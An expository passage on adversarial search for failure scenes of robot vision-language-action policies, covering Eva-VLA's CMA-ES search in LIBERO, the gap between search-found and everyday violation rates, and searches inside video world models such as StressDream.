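Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, search over physical conditions in LIBERO: how an object is turned, where a lamp shines and how brightly, or where a picture such as a barcode lies on the table. Their method, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over these settings. In each round it draws ten samples, tests the policy with them, and shifts the distribution towards those that changed the robot's movements most or made it fail. With 50 rounds, it can try 500 settings. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ show how much the search adds to random sampling:

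| Change | Failures in unchanged scenes | With random settings | With settings found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Picture on the table | 4% | 12% | 46% |

The search targeted bad lighting settings and still reached only 12%. This is better evidence that $\pi_{0.5}$ can cope with a lamp in almost any position than a random test that finds no problem, because a random test may have missed the bad settings.

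The 86% is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues let objects start in any orientation, including knocked over, and they don't describe a check that the task is still possible. If no gripper could pick up a bowl that starts upside down, we learn nothing about $\pi_{0.5}$ when it fails. RedVLA's human check is slower but excludes most such scenes.

But some of these failures can be corrected. When Liu and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on the scenes they had found, its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures, while its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

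### Why a found rate isn't an everyday rate

A search looks for the worst scene, whereas a user meets scenes in whatever proportions the workplace produces. The everyday rate is therefore an average weighted by those proportions, like the site forecast for table heights. Here is an invented kitchen:

| Scene | Share of tasks | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No knife on the table | 97.0% | 0% |
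| A knife out of the arm's way | 2.9% | 5% |
| A knife in the position that the search found | 0.1% | 95% |

The everyday rate is

$$0.029\times0.05 + 0.001\times0.95 = 0.0024$$

or about one task in 400. The search would report 95% for the same policy. But the small rate is no reason to ignore the knife, because a robot that does 100 tasks a day would have a violation about every four days.

The real experiments show the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues recorded violations in 0.5% of rollouts in LIBERO's ordinary scenes, with no object added, and in 93.2% after the search. Neither is the rate for a real kitchen, which would contain more hazards than the ordinary scenes and far fewer than the searched ones. Liu and colleagues found that the dangerous region can be narrow. On one set of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed 98% of the time with rotations drawn from the distribution the search found.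 When they made that distribution ten times wider, the policy failed 18% of the time, the same as with random rotations.

Everyday violation rates also matter for judging the guard. The invented kitchen would have 24 violations in 10,000 tasks. If the guard worked as well there as on its familiar tasks, it would prevent about 16 of them but cause about 400 harmless tasks to fail. That might be acceptable if a violation could injure someone, but probably not if the worst outcome is a knocked-over cup. The guard's results table isn't enough to judge this tradeoff, because nearly every rollout in its safety test was dangerous.

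Rates found by search are useful for comparing two policies if both get the same number of attempts, the same objects and the same starting scenes. Doubling the number of attempts can raise the rate even when the policy hasn't changed, so testers should always report that number with the rate.

### When the search runs inside a video world model

LIBERO already contains the bottle, the stove and the knife as 3D models. For a scene that nobody has modelled, a tester could move the hazard with an image editor and run each rollout in a video world model. The search would then see only the predicted cost, which is the true cost plus an error:

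$$\hat{C}(s_0) = C(s_0) + \varepsilon(s_0)$$

Maximising $\hat{C}$ favours dangerous scenes, but it also favours scenes where the world model wrongly shows harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate scenes are dangerous, and the world model shows harm in half of those and in 5% of the safe ones. The search would then find about 55 scenes that look dangerous, of which only 5 are. Searching more candidates would find more of both kinds without improving the proportion.

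RedVLA also relies on the effect of a 1 cm change. WorldFailBench, which includes tests of scene changes that turn success into failure, found substantial gaps in how seven world models reproduce policy failures. An error in the generated video might therefore misdirect each step of the search.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, study a related search in video world models. They keep the starting scene and the robot's movements fixed, and search over the random noise from which the model generates its video. The same movement can have several outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above the table, for instance, the beans may or may not spill, and one generated video shows only one possibility. To find the bad outcome, a vision-language model answers whether the beans spill in the video, and the computer adjusts the noise to increase

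$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

This score doesn't rule out impossible spills, so Seo and colleagues add a term that keeps the noise similar to the noise used in training. For Ctrl-World, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers, and ordinary noise of that size has a length close to $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$. The term penalises noise that is much longer or shorter than this, or that contains patterns.

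One experiment tested the importance of this term on a simulated car that sometimes steers the wrong way, for which the routes that might end in a crash could be calculated. With the term, the search found most of the possible crashes and rarely produced false ones, but without it, the search often showed crashes on safe routes.

On six tasks with a robot arm, the search raised the share of real failures that Ctrl-World could reproduce from 54% to 94%. But all 100 test cases were failures, so a method that showed failure every time would have scored 100%. The individual examples are more reassuring, because the search produced a spill from the open bag of coffee but not from a closed one or from an open bag of sticky sweets. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their term only keeps the video close to what is likely under the world model, which may still be physically wrong. For example, the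 search won't find a broken bottle if the model has never learned that bottles can break.

Other recent work looks for the simulator's errors directly. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for valid starting states or opening movements that make a world model's prediction fail. A tester could run this search first and then avoid the regions where it finds failures, but the search needs a reference environment to tell when a prediction is wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a network that scores how unreliable each eight-frame video clip is. The network learns from recordings of both successful and failed attempts, since a video of a robot failing can be accurate. A search for dangerous scenes could use this score to discount suspicious ones, but the score may be unreliable for scenes unlike the recordings.

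*WoVR* (2026) describes starting some rollouts close to the critical moment, so that errors have less time to build up beforehand. The same approach would suit a hazard search. For example, to test whether the gripper will hit a hand beside the red block, the video can start from a photograph taken during one of the policy's own rollouts, when the arm was 10 cm away.

Even with these precautions, a failure found in a generated video should count against the policy only after the same failure occurs in a physics simulator or with props on the real robot. Rerunning the video with fresh noise isn't enough, because an error that the world model makes every time will appear again.
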